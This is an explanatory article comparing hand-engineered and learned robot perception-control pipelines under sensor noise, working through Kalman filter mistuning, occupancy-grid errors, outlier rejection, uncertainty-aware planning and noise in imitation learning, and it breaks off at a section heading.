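# Hand-Engineered and Learned Perception-Control Pipelines under Sensor Noise

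## What are the two kinds of pipeline, and how do sensors go wrong?

A perception-control pipeline is the software that turns the sensor readings of a robot or vehicle into movement. Engineers build one in two main ways. A hand-engineered (or classical) pipeline is a chain of modules with explicit models and rules, typically one each for localization, mapping, planning and control. A learned policy is a function from observations to actions whose parameters are learned, either from recorded demonstrations (imitation learning) or through trial and error with a reward (reinforcement learning). An end-to-end policy is a single trained system that turns raw sensor data into an action or a planned trajectory. Hybrid pipelines combine learned modules with hand-engineered ones.

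Both kinds of pipeline depend on sensors that make errors. Random noise disturbs camera images, dirt settles on lenses, mounts shift and frames arrive late. How much harm an error does depends on how the software uses the reading, and the two kinds use readings quite differently. For a long time few people compared them. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Motion planning and control for mobile robot navigation using machine learning*, observed that classical planners and learned navigators each dominated in a largely separate research community, and that no systematic comparison existed.

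### From pixels to motor command

Mishkin, Dosovitskiy and Koltun built both kinds of pipeline for the same simulated robot in *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (2019). The robot is an upright cylinder 1.09 metres tall. Its camera provides a colour image and a depth map, which gives the distance to the surface seen at each pixel. The robot has to reach a goal in an unfamiliar building, and at every step it receives the goal's distance and direction. It chooses one of three commands (forward, turn left, turn right) about ten times a second.

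In the hand-engineered version, the images go first to the localizer, a widely used program called ORB-SLAM2. It picks out distinctive points in each image, matches them against a sparse three-dimensional map that it builds as it goes, and outputs the camera's position and orientation. If it cannot match enough points, it outputs a failure flag, and the pipeline discards the map and starts a new one.

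The mapper combines this pose with the depth map. It converts the depth pixels into points in space, drops those at floor level or above the robot's height, and counts the rest in each 10-centimetre cell of a top-down grid. It marks a cell as an obstacle if the count exceeds a threshold. Each cell keeps the highest count it has ever received.

The planner treats the grid as a graph in which every free cell connects to its eight neighbours. Diagonal steps have length √2 instead of 1, and cells the camera has not yet covered count as free. The D* Lite algorithm finds the shortest path to the goal and, when new obstacles appear, recalculates only the distances they affect. The controller then picks a waypoint a fixed distance along the path. It commands a turn if the robot's heading is off by more than a set angle, and "forward" otherwise. Robots with continuously adjustable motors would normally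 use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which computes the command from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Many also split planning between a global planner that finds a coarse route and a local planner that computes safe velocities on a finer map.

Between camera and motor, this pipeline produces a pose, a grid and a path, all of which an engineer can inspect. The pose and the grid are its state estimate, an explicit best guess of where the robot is and what surrounds it. Many pipelines attach an uncertainty to that guess, often with a Kalman filter.

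The end-to-end version receives much the same information but skips those intermediate products. Its input is a stack of the four most recent observations: colour image, depth map, previous actions, and the distance and direction to the goal. Convolutional networks process the images, smaller networks process the rest, and a final network predicts, for each of the three commands, how the distance and direction to the goal would change over the next several steps. The robot executes the command with the best prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights over five million steps, or 5.8 days of simulated experience, so that its predictions match what actually happened. No part of the network is designed to represent a pose or a path, although Mishkin and colleagues also made a variant with a map-like layer to see more of what goes on inside.

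"Hand-engineered" means that people chose the pipeline's structure and rules, but some of its numbers still come from data, so the two kinds are not completely distinct. The researchers tuned the obstacle threshold and the controller's distances and angle on the training buildings.

### Most working systems mix the two

According to Xiao and colleagues, learning in navigation can replace the whole stack, one subsystem such as the local planner, or a single component within the stack. Xu, Xiao and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Methods for Local Motion Planning*, describe a learned policy that reads the sensors once a second and sets only the parameters of a classical local planner. The end-to-end alternative on the same robot outputs forward and turning velocities directly, every 0.2 seconds. The explorer in *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021) learns more of the stack,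 including mapping, pose estimation, the choice of distant goals and the low-level movement, but keeps a hand-written path planner in the middle.

Sometimes the learned part is a single decision. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022), a "classical" and a "modular learning" robot both build a map labelled with object types. The classical one heads for the nearest unexplored region regardless of which object it is looking for, while the modular learning one uses a learned rule to choose where to look.

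Driving software shows the same mixture on a larger scale. Autoware, an open-source driving project, uses a rule-based stack by default, but its *Autonomous driving stack architecture* notes that many of the perception modules in that stack already use learned models. According to Autoware's *Perception component design*, neural networks find cars and pedestrians in camera images and in the point clouds of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Conventional algorithms group loose lidar points into clusters, separate obstacles from the ground and keep a grid of blind spots.

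The term "end-to-end" is now used loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many systems called end-to-end retain object lists, bird's-eye-view maps and safety filters, and count as end-to-end because training couples all of these parts to the final driving behaviour. Production systems also pair the learned driver with a separate safety component. NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a classical safety stack in parallel with an end-to-end stack. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, but that layer is itself AI-based, so it should not be classed as hand-written.

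A finding that a classical method beat a learned one is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part was learned. The learned part could be the detector, the planner, a single exploration rule or the entire pipeline.

### What happens to the signal

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, the sensor's own software, and combinations of these. This suits a safety engineer looking for a cause, but sorting faults by their effect on the signal is more useful for predicting how a pipeline will behave, since a cracked lens and mud can spoil an image in much the same way.

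**Independent noise** is random error in each reading that doesn't depend on the errors in other readings. A depth camera facing a wall two metres away might read 1.99, 2.02 and 2.00 metres in successive frames. *Noise Analysis and Modeling of the PMD Flexx2 Depth Camera* (2024) models one such camera this way, with a separate Gaussian error at each pixel. Averaging *n* readings reduces the typical error by a factor of √*n*.

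The size of the noise can vary with distance. Stereo and structured-light cameras compute depth from disparity, the apparent shift of a point between two viewpoints. Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so a fixed error in disparity causes a larger depth error far away, where the disparity is small. *Influence of Depth Camera Noise Models on Respiration Estimation* (2024) gives the depth error as σ_Z = (m/fb)·Z²·σ_p, where Z is the depth, σ_p the spread of the (normalized) disparity, f the focal length, b the distance between the viewpoints and m a scale factor. Because the error grows with the square of the depth, a camera with a typical error of 1 centimetre at 1 metre has one of 16 centimetres at 4 metres, which is wider than a cell in the grid above.

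**Correlated noise** is also random, but neighbouring errors resemble each other. A depth camera might read slightly long for several seconds and then slightly short. Averaging helps much less with this kind of noise. If every pair of readings has correlation ρ, the typical error of their mean never falls below √ρ times that of a single reading, however many are averaged. With ρ = 0.5, that floor is about 71%. Errors can also cluster in space, for instance along the outline of a chair, where light from the chair lands on the wrong pixels. Possenti and colleagues include faults with and without correlation over time in their fault-injection software, which deliberately corrupts recorded sensor data. Some faults keep one random pattern throughout a burst (an unbroken run of faulty frames), and others draw a new pattern for every frame.

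**Constant bias** shifts all readings the same way, so averaging does not remove it. It usually comes from miscalibration. If a knock tilts the camera by two degrees and the software still assumes the old angle, the floor four metres ahead appears about 14 centimetres too high or too low. If it appears too high, the mapper may fill its grid with obstacles that do not exist. Slow drift poses a different problem, because the system keeps running while its sensors' readings gradually diverge.

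The effect of **missing frames** depends on what the software substitutes for them. In the software of Possenti and colleagues, a silent camera failure repeats the last good image, which looks normal. A silent lidar failure delivers an empty point cloud, which is easy to detect, but a module that does not check for it could mistake it for open ground.

**Delay** means that a correct reading arrives too late. Possenti and colleagues simulate delays of one to eight frames, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for a camera at 10 frames a second. With the longest delay, a robot moving towards a wall at one metre a second is 80 centimetres closer to it than its latest image shows.

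**An obscured view** removes part of the information before it reaches the detector. Low sun saturates a region of the image, and mud on the lens hides the same patch in frame after frame. Fog weakens the signal more with distance. The same software's fog model multiplies the strength of a lidar return from range *r* by exp(−2α*r*), where α measures the fog's density, and removes returns from beyond 3.912/α. With α = 0.04 per metre, an object 25 metres away returns 14% of its clear-air signal, and objects beyond about 98 metres return nothing. The formula is more a scale of severity than a prediction of how far a real lidar reaches.

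Sensor noise consists of independent and correlated errors. Bias, missing frames, delay and an obscured view count as sensing degradation when they persist.

All of these differ from a change in the scene itself, where the sensors work perfectly but the world is unlike the one the system was trained or tuned for. Autoware's example is that driving in London is very different from driving in Mumbai. A planner trained in London would meet unfamiliar traffic in Mumbai even with clean lenses. Hand-engineered pipelines can fail this way too. Each cell in the grid described earlier keeps its highest count, so a person who walks through the room can leave a trail of permanent obstacles. That rule does no harm in the static buildings, empty or furnished, where its designers used it.

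Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training or tuning and those of use, so in practice it overlaps with sensing problems. A smear of dirt on the lens is a sensing problem, but it is also an unfamiliar input for a policy trained only on clean images. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) separates the two in its equations, with one term for measurement noise and another for unmeasured conditions such as lighting, weather and moving objects. This distinction helps in choosing a fix, because cleaning the lens removes the smear but does not help a system facing conditions it was not trained or tuned for, such as the streets of Mumbai.

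### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs the system on recorded data and scores its outputs, for example by the average distance between its planned trajectory and the one a human driver took. The next frame comes from the recording, whatever the system outputs. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with others or recovery from a mistake. In a closed-loop test, on a physical machine or in a simulator, the system's actions determine what it senses next. If noise makes the robot turn ten degrees too far, its next image shows a different part of the room, and it has to continue from there. Some benchmarks fall in between, letting the vehicle move freely while the traffic around it only replays recorded paths. Sensor errors matter largely because of their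 effects over time, so closed-loop results deserve more weight for most questions about noise.

### Clean score, retention and crossing level

Let S(*s*) be a system's score at noise level *s*, where higher is better, and let S(0) be its score with clean sensing. For a navigating robot, the score could be the share of trials in which it reaches the goal. Retention is the ratio S(*s*)/S(0), the share of its clean score that the system keeps. The same idea appears in *Robo3D* (2023) as "resilience rate", in *MSC-Bench* (2025) as a "resilience score" that averages over three levels of severity, and in *Robust Onion* (2026) as "relative robustness". The crossing level of two systems is the noise level at which their scores are equal.

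In an invented example, Robot A reaches 90% of its goals with clean sensing and loses 15 percentage points with each step of noise. Robot B starts at 60% and loses 5 points per step.

| Noise level | A: goals reached | A: retention | B: goals reached | B: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 67% | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 45% | 50% | 45% | 75% |
| 4 | 30% | 33% | 40% | 67% |

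A has the better clean score, and B has the better retention at every level of noise. A reaches more goals at level 2 and B reaches more at level 4, with their scores crossing at level 3. A robot's score under noise is its clean score multiplied by its retention. Because A's clean score is 1.5 times B's, B overtakes A only once its retention is more than 1.5 times A's. B's retention is 1.25 times A's at level 2 and twice A's at level 4.

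High retention therefore doesn't show that a robot performs well. A policy that issued the same commands whatever the camera showed would have 100% retention but would rarely reach its goal. *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026) notes that a small loss after a change in the environment measures sensitivity to change, not the quality of navigation. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) cautions that a model can show high retention because its clean baseline is low.

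The crossing level, where two systems change rank, also needs careful interpretation. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) explains changes of rank by treating accuracy as a nearly straight line against noise, with a different slope for each model. Two straight lines cross at most once, but real curves may bend, cross twice, or cross only at noise levels that no working sensor produces. A crossing level also applies to only one type of error. The level at which two robots change rank under Gaussian depth noise does not predict the level at which they would under delay.

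## How does a sensor error travel through a hand-engineered pipeline?

In a hand-engineered pipeline, each module passes its output to the next, which usually treats it as exact. A bad range reading can shift the estimated position, the shifted position can put a wall in the wrong cells of the map, and the planner can then send the robot around a wall that isn't there. Some modules shrink an error and others enlarge it. Localization, where many pipelines use a Kalman filter, is the first stage that can shrink it.

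### The Kalman filter

The filter comes from Kalman's *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960). For each quantity it tracks, it stores an estimate *x* and a variance *P*, the expected squared error of that estimate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the general algorithm in matrix form. For a single quantity, such as a robot's position along a corridor, the algorithm is a few lines of arithmetic.

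If the robot moves at random between readings (a "random walk"), the prediction step leaves the estimate *x* unchanged but increases its variance *P* by the variance *Q* of the robot's movement: *P*⁻ = *P* + *Q*. The filter then computes the gain, *K* = *P*⁻/(*P*⁻ + *R*), where *R* is the variance of the sensor noise. When a reading *z* arrives, the update step moves the estimate by a fraction *K* of the difference *z* − *x* and reduces the variance to *P* = (1 − *K*)*P*⁻. A noisy sensor has a large *R* and therefore a small gain, so its readings barely move the estimate.

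Let *Q* be 0.01 and *R* be 0.04, in square metres. The robot moves about 10 centimetres between readings, and a reading is typically 20 centimetres off. After several steps the gain settles at 0.39 and the variance at 0.016, a typical error of 12 centimetres. This is smaller than the typical error of a single reading because the filter combines each reading with the earlier ones.

Suppose dirt on the sensor raises the true noise variance to 0.36 (a typical error of 60 centimetres), while *R* in the software stays at 0.04. The gain then stays at 0.39, which is far too high for such poor readings. After each step, the new error contains a fraction 1 − *K* of the old error and the new movement, plus a fraction *K* of the sensor noise. The actual error variance *E* therefore settles at *E* = (1 − *K*)²(*E* + *Q*) + *K*² × 0.36, which gives 0.093. A filter with the correct *R* would use a gain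 of 0.15 and have an error variance of 0.055.

| Situation | Gain | Reported variance | Actual variance | Typical actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor as good as assumed | 0.39 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 12 cm |
| Sensor worse, filter unchanged | 0.39 | 0.016 | 0.093 | 31 cm |
| Sensor worse, filter retuned | 0.15 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 23 cm |

The outdated setting makes the estimate worse than it needs to be, and it gives the planner an error variance of 0.016 when the true variance is six times larger. *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers* (2024) draws the same distinction between the ideal, calculated and true error variances for filters with a wrong *Q*.

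The formulas for *K* and *P* do not contain the readings, so the reported variance stays at 0.016 however widely the readings scatter. The surprises in this example have a variance of 0.46, while the filter's own figures imply 0.066. This mismatch is evidence of a problem, but the standard filter uses a surprise only to move the estimate.

### Why the noise settings are often wrong

Welch and Bishop (1995) write in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* that engineers usually measure *R* before operation, because they can take sample readings offline. Welch and Bishop also warn that measurement error often varies. In their own tracking system, which sights beacons on a ceiling, nearby beacons give less noise than distant ones. The stereo depth camera described earlier has a typical error 16 times larger at 4 metres than at 1, so its variance is 256 times larger and no single *R* fits both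 distances.

*When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (2026) explains that many engineers typically tune measurement variances until a given robot performs acceptably in its usual surroundings, rather than aiming for the true values, and that the reported variance then often understates the real uncertainty. Sensor characteristics also change with the environment and often need recalibration, as *Supervisory Measurement-Guided Noise Covariance Estimation* (2025) notes. *Joint State and Noise Covariance Estimation* (2025) calls estimating these noise settings an unsolved and understudied problem.

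A wrong *Q* can be worse. If engineers set it far too low, the gain shrinks towards zero and the filter gives almost no weight to good readings. The error can then keep growing, which is called divergence. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) links divergence to filters that underestimate their own error.

### Bias and correlated errors

Even with a correct *R*, the filter's reported variance can be wrong if successive sensor errors are correlated. Suppose the noise variance in the corridor example is still 0.04, as the filter assumes, but each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. The filter still reports a variance of 0.016 for its estimate, while the actual variance rises to 0.039.

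*You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) gives a stronger case, the average of 1,000 consecutive values in which each value has a correlation of 0.99 with the next. The variance of the average is 179 times what it would be if the values were independent, so the 1,000 values carry about as much information as five or six independent ones.

A constant bias eventually passes through the filter in full. If every reading in the corridor is 30 centimetres too long, each update closes 39% of the remaining gap between the estimate and the biased readings, so the estimate has absorbed 92% of the bias after five readings. A smaller gain only delays this. Once the estimate has absorbed the full bias, the surprises are back to their normal size and can't be used to detect it.

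Rønning and colleagues tested four filters that estimate a vehicle's motion from lidar scans, three of which also used an inertial sensor, on 67 recorded tracks. On twelve outdoor tracks with plenty of distinct geometry, the three filters that used an inertial sensor had median errors below 30 centimetres. But the true position almost never fell inside the region to which the filters assigned 90% probability, and across all the tracks the reported variances were too small by factors of a hundred to ten million. In the worst case, an urban tunnel, one filter reported an uncertainty of centimetres when its estimate was kilometres off.

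The filters understate their position error mainly because they assume that the errors in the measured points are independent. One of the filters, Fast-LIO2, assigns a variance of 0.001 square metres to each of roughly 5,700 matched points in a scan. If those errors were independent, the position would be accurate to 0.7 millimetres, but on the same track it was accurate to about 6 centimetres. A calibration error, a clock offset between sensors or drift in the map displaces all the points together, and sampling more points does not reveal it. To make the reported uncertainty match the real error, Rønning and colleagues would have had to count each scan as only one or two independent points.

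They also tried adding a shared displacement to the noise model, but this worked only when they assumed a displacement of 1.1 metres, and the scans showed one of 4 millimetres. They concluded that the missing uncertainty lies in the map, which these filters treat as exact. All four filters have the same basic design, so the result may not extend to other designs. A fifth system, which keeps a window of past scans, was overconfident by a factor of only about 30. The reference positions also contain errors, but comparing three of the filters with each other, without any reference, still showed overconfidence by a factor of at least 180 on the easy tracks.

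### Defences against bad readings

A common defence, called a gate, is to reject a reading if its surprise is too large. The filter squares the surprise, divides it by the surprise's predicted variance, *P*⁻ + *R*, and discards the reading if the result exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10.83, a filter with correct settings would discard one good single-number reading in a thousand. The same test can also be used to trigger an alarm.

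The gate relies on settings that are often wrong. In the corridor example, a gate switched on after the sensor had degraded would at first discard about one reading in five, even though none of those readings is an outlier for the degraded sensor.

*FusionCore* (Kharwar, 2026) describes a case in which a GPS receiver understated its error. A Segway robot drove around a university campus with a receiver whose declared error was 3 metres. If that were right and the errors were Gaussian in each horizontal direction, 95% of fixes would lie within about 7 metres of the true position. The actual 95% distance ranged from 10 to 53 metres across the twelve recordings. According to Kharwar, a widely used filter package called robot_localization therefore rejected many useful fixes and relied on counting wheel turns instead. Its root-mean-square errors exceeded 265 metres on two recordings. Kharwar's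 own filter, which adjusts its noise settings during operation, had errors of 50 and 12 metres on the same two.

Kharwar is testing his own software and infers the rejections from the rate of drift. The GPS errors also don't fully explain how far off robot_localization was, since it was off by 11.5 metres on one day and 55.7 metres on another with nearly the same spread of GPS errors.

A looser gate can also accept bad fixes. In one recording, just after 211 seconds without GPS, 105 fixes in a row were wrong by 720 to 840 metres. Kharwar's filter had widened its gate because its position estimate had become uncertain, so it accepted these fixes, and its error rose to 788 metres before it recovered. The stricter gate in robot_localization rejected them. Kharwar proposes rejecting any fix that implies a speed above a limit such as 20 metres a second, and gives the implied speed here as about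 3,400. But 720 metres in 211 seconds is only 3.4 metres a second, so a limit that rejects these fixes would have to be below that, close to the Segway's actual speed of about 1.5.

Another defence, RANSAC (random sample consensus), looks for the largest group of readings that agree with each other. To estimate camera motion from matched image points, it picks a few matches at random, computes the motion they imply and counts how many other matches fit. It repeats this many times and keeps the motion that fits the most matches. If half the matches are good and each sample needs three, 35 attempts give a 99% chance of drawing at least one sample with only good matches. If only 30% are good, it takes 169 attempts. The method assumes that wrong matches disagree with each other. When a bus fills most of the image, the matches on the bus agree, and RANSAC may report the camera's motion relative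 to the bus.

Robust loss functions keep all the readings but limit how much each one can influence the estimate. Ordinary least squares penalizes the square of an error, so a reading that is ten times further off has ten times the influence. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a chosen limit, which caps the influence. For five distance readings of 1.99, 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 5.00 metres, the mean is 2.60 metres, while the Huber estimate with a limit of 5 centimetres is 2.02 metres. If a reflection had made three of the five readings about 5 metres, the Huber estimate would have been near 5 metres too.

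Sensor fusion can remove a bias that averaging leaves in place. A gyroscope with a constant error of 8 milliradians a second drifts 55 degrees off heading in two minutes. FusionCore treats that bias as one more unknown and estimates it within 40 seconds by comparing the gyroscope with other sensors. This works only while another sensor supplies the missing information. In the recording with the longest GPS outage, 7.7 minutes, small remaining heading errors accumulated, and FusionCore did worse than robot_localization (49 metres against 18). Extra unknowns like this one can also absorb unrelated errors. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* calls them a "dumping ground" for uncertainty, because the differences between predicted and actual measurements can then look small and the variances consistent while the position is wrong.

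### How errors enter the map

The occupancy grid was developed to cope with poor sensors. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* recounts that cheap sonar had beams 30 degrees wide, too wide to pinpoint an object. Robot builders at the university divided the space into cells and accumulated evidence about whether each cell was occupied.

The usual version of an occupancy grid stores the log-odds of occupancy, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and adds a fixed amount for each hit. If one hit raises the probability from 50% to 70%, five independent hits raise it to 98.6%. If the five hits all come from one frozen camera image, the grid still adds all five and reaches 98.6%, although there has been only one observation and the probability should be 70%.

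Designers have partial remedies for the false confidence that repeated observations can create. *Odometry-Aided Real-Time Mapping for Underwater Robots Using Forward-Looking Sonar* (2026) updates each cell at most once per frame, but it still treats different frames as approximately independent. A cell without a new hit also keeps its old value, so a run of false echoes leaves a lasting obstacle. *Large-Scale Continuous Occupancy Mapping via Variance-Weighted Submap Joining* (2026) averages the log-odds instead of summing them, so repeating an observation does not make the value more extreme. However, it also counts the observations, and a higher count gives the value more weight.

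Lecture slides from the University of Washington list further assumptions of the standard grid: cells are independent of each other, the world is static, and the robot's positions are known. Because the mapper treats the positions as known, localization errors enter the map. If the estimated heading is two degrees off, a wall five metres away appears 17 centimetres from its true place, more than the width of a 10-centimetre cell. When the heading estimate becomes accurate again, the mapper draws the wall a second time in the right place, so the map has two walls. A localizer that matches new scans against this map then carries the error into its position estimates.

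### Small errors with abrupt effects

So far the damage has mostly grown in proportion to the error. Elsewhere the pipeline makes yes-or-no decisions, and a small change in the input can flip them.

In visual tracking, a modest increase in noise can eliminate most matches between images. ORB-SLAM2, the simulated robot's localizer, describes the area around each distinctive image point (keypoint) with 256 bits, each recording which of two nearby pixels is brighter. Noise flips some of these bits. Suppose the program accepts a match when no more than 50 bits differ. If noise flips each bit independently with a probability of 15%, about 98% of the keypoints still match. At 25%, only about 3% do. Blur, darkness and blank walls also leave the program with too few matches, because it finds too few keypoints to begin with.

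A camera's position and orientation have six unknowns, and each matched point supplies two equations, so at least three points are needed. Practical systems require many more because some matches will be wrong, and they output no position when they have too few. The simulated robot discards its map at once when this happens, but a robot can instead keep estimating its position from its wheel sensors for a while. After a restart, the visual system may report positions in a new coordinate frame, and the filter's gate rejects them. After ten rejections in a row, FusionCore aligns the new map with its own current estimate, so the alignment includes any drift up to that moment.

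Thresholds in the map have a similar effect. *Bayesian Optimization for Learning Nonlinear MPC in Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that computes each cell's occupancy probability from the distance between the cell's centre and the nearest lidar point. The planner treats a cell as a hard obstacle if its probability is at least 0.45. Otherwise, the cell only adds to a path's cost. With the published settings, a cell becomes a hard obstacle when the nearest point is within about 6 millimetres of its centre, so a millimetre of noise can make a passable cell impassable. The system rebuilds this grid from the latest scan at every planning cycle, so a false obstacle disappears quickly, but earlier scans can't be used to correct it.

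One map cell falsely marked as occupied can change the whole route. Suppose a robot 50 centimetres wide has to pass through a doorway one metre wide. Planners commonly enlarge every obstacle by half the robot's width so that they can treat the robot as a point, which narrows this doorway to 50 centimetres. A false 10-centimetre cell in the middle, enlarged by 25 centimetres on each side, becomes 60 centimetres wide and closes the gap, so the planner finds a long detour or no path.

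The planner can also fail by treating an estimate as exact. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly computes the best sequence of commands over a short horizon, carries out the first command and then starts again. The standard formulation, set out in *VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026), takes the current state as a known input, without a variance. Acting on the best estimate as if it were exact is optimal for a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, though even then the controller has no guaranteed margin against errors in the model. A quadratic cost does not suit obstacles such as walls, because being five centimetres off course may be harmless in the middle of a corridor but cause a collision next to a wall.

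### Planning with uncertainty

The planner can allow for sensor error if it receives the uncertainty as well as the estimate. The simplest way to use the uncertainty is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a collision. If the error is Gaussian and the limit is 5% for each wall, the robot's estimated distance from each wall has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations of the error.

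In the doorway, the robot has 25 centimetres to spare on each side. With the correctly tuned filter from the degraded-sensor example, the planner requires a margin of 39 centimetres and rejects the route. With the overconfident filter, it computes a required margin of 21 centimetres and sends the robot through, although the real chance of hitting each doorpost is about one in five. Chance constraints limit collision risk reliably only when the variance they receive is accurate. An accurate variance can also make the planner so cautious that the robot may not be able to travel far in a building full of narrow doors.

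Belief-space planning also predicts how the uncertainty will change along each route. If the robot in the corridor example gets no position readings for 20 steps, its variance grows from 0.016 to 0.216, a typical error of 46 centimetres. The planner may then choose a longer route past recognizable landmarks, where the error stays near 12 centimetres. The size of the problem makes this difficult. A robot's position and heading on a floor take three numbers to describe, or nine with their variances and correlations. A filter with 23 quantities, like FusionCore, needs 299. The planner also has to consider readings it has not yet received, so practical methods use approximations, such as assuming that each future reading will be the most likely one.

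Tube-based MPC replaces probabilities with a hard limit on the error. It plans a central path, and a feedback controller keeps the robot within a "tube" around it. If disturbances push the robot by at most 5 centimetres per step and the controller removes 40% of any deviation, the deviation never exceeds 5/0.4 = 12.5 centimetres. The planner treats every wall as that much closer, so the path is safe as long as the limit holds. That is a large assumption for cameras. Trisovic and colleagues point out that perception errors are hard to bound reliably, because they mix small noise with occasional large outliers and vary with lighting and viewing angle. A limit wide enough for the outliers may leave no room to drive. Other variants of MPC plan for several sampled versions of the road ahead (multistage MPC) or for a whole family of possible error distributions (distributionally robust MPC).

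Planning can also take too long for real-time control. Trisovic and colleagues tested a planner for a small race car that computes two trajectories at once, a fast one and a safe one that ends within the camera's field of view. Looking 25 steps ahead, it took an average of 545 milliseconds per decision in simulation, while the control loop on their physical car runs every 33 milliseconds. An ordinary planner that looked six steps ahead needed 35 milliseconds, so much of the difference probably comes from the longer horizon. However, the six-step planner's laps were 7.5% slower than those of a long-horizon planner with perfect information. The researchers then trained a neural network to set the six-step planner's cost function from noisy camera data. With the network, the planner needed 32 milliseconds, and its laps were only 0.6% slower than those of the planner with perfect information.

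## How does a learned policy respond to a sensor error?

A learned policy's response to a sensor error depends on what errors its training data contained, because training fixes how strongly the policy reacts to each input. If one input was noisy during training, the policy learns to rely on it less. If every input was clean, a noisy reading is unlike anything in the training data, and the policy's reaction is hard to predict. A learned policy usually has no explicit noise setting like a Kalman filter's *R*, which an engineer can look up and change.

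### Noise that was in the training data

Suppose a policy learns from human demonstrations to move a gripper towards an object, and the recorded object positions contain random noise. The demonstrators saw the true position, so their movements did not follow the noise. A policy that reacted fully to every reading would therefore match them poorly, and training produces a weaker reaction. In the simplest case, with one noisy input and a linear relationship, the reaction shrinks by the errors-in-variables factor:

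signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The signal variance measures how much the true position varies across the demonstrations. If the true position has a standard deviation of 30 mm and the noise has a standard deviation of 12 mm, the factor is 900/(900 + 144) = 0.86, so a 10 mm shift in the reading moves the gripper's target by 8.6 mm. The Kalman gain, *P*⁻/(*P*⁻ + *R*), has the same form because it also weighs a reading against what is already known.

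Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, tested this formula on simulated robot arms that fit a nut onto a peg or move a can. Malili added Gaussian noise to the object positions in 200 human demonstrations of each task and trained policies on them. Malili then shifted the observed object position by 5 mm in each direction and compared the change in commanded movement with that of a policy trained without noise. Most of the tests used diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. With 12 mm of noise in the nut task, the formula predicted that these policies would be 86% as sensitive to the object's position as policies trained without noise, but they were 23% as sensitive.

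Malili's explanation is that the policies had a second source of information. Demonstrators steer towards the object, so the position of the robot's hand partly reveals where the object is, and the readings of the hand and gripper were free of noise. The policies combined the noisy reading with an estimate based on these clean ones, which Malili calls a proprioceptive anchor (proprioception is the sensing of one's own body). The revised law is

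α = *V*/(*V* + *s*²)

where α is the share of clean sensitivity that remains, *s*² is the noise variance, and *V* is the error variance of the anchor. The diffusion policies in the nut task acted as if the anchor were accurate to about 6.5 mm, which gives 42/(42 + 144) = 0.23.

Engineers cannot yet calculate *V* from the demonstrations, because the standard statistical models that Malili tried gave values several times too large. Malili estimated *V* from the policies trained with 12 mm of noise and used it to predict α at other noise levels. All ten predictions fell within tolerances set in advance, with an average error of 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the original formula. *V* also differs between types of policy. With 24 mm of noise in the nut task, the diffusion policies kept 9% of their sensitivity, while a simpler network that outputs its actions directly kept 32%. The original formula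 predicted 60% for both.

A policy that overestimated the noise could show the same loss of sensitivity, but it would also pull its estimates towards the average object position when the readings were perfect. This explanation predicts a pull of 0.37 to 0.75, whereas Malili measured at most 0.05 on the same scale. More training data also reduced the loss in the nut task, where the simpler network kept 36% of its sensitivity when trained on 50 demonstrations and 60% when trained on 200. With little data, a network can fit the link between hand and object too closely and then rely on it too much.

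In closed loop, a robot loses most or all of the protection that low sensitivity would otherwise give it against bad readings. In the demonstrations, a person who could see the object moved the hand, so the hand's position indicated where the object was. In use, the policy moves the hand, so the position shows only where the policy has been heading. If every reading is 10 mm too far left, the hand drifts left, and its position then seems consistent with the error. All 24 noise-trained policies followed a constant offset more closely than α implied. Of the 15 that met the conditions for a clear test, eight followed the offset fully or almost fully, and seven followed it partly.

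Noise training also made the diffusion policies worse at moving the can when readings were perfect. Success was 100% for policies trained without noise and 88%, 65% and 22% for those trained with 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise. When Malili added 12 mm of noise to the readings during use, none of the noise-trained diffusion policies beat the clean-trained version on average. But in the nut task, noise training raised the simpler networks' success under noise by 17 to 30 percentage points.

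In a final test, Malili used α to predict the success rates of new diffusion policies before running them. The predicted rates were 76% and 40%, and the actual rates were 76% and 38%. The amount of noise in training predicted success equally well, so the loss of sensitivity may not be the cause of the failures. All of these experiments used simulated arms, artificial noise and an object position supplied as numbers, so policies that work from camera images may behave differently.

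### Noise that was not in the training data

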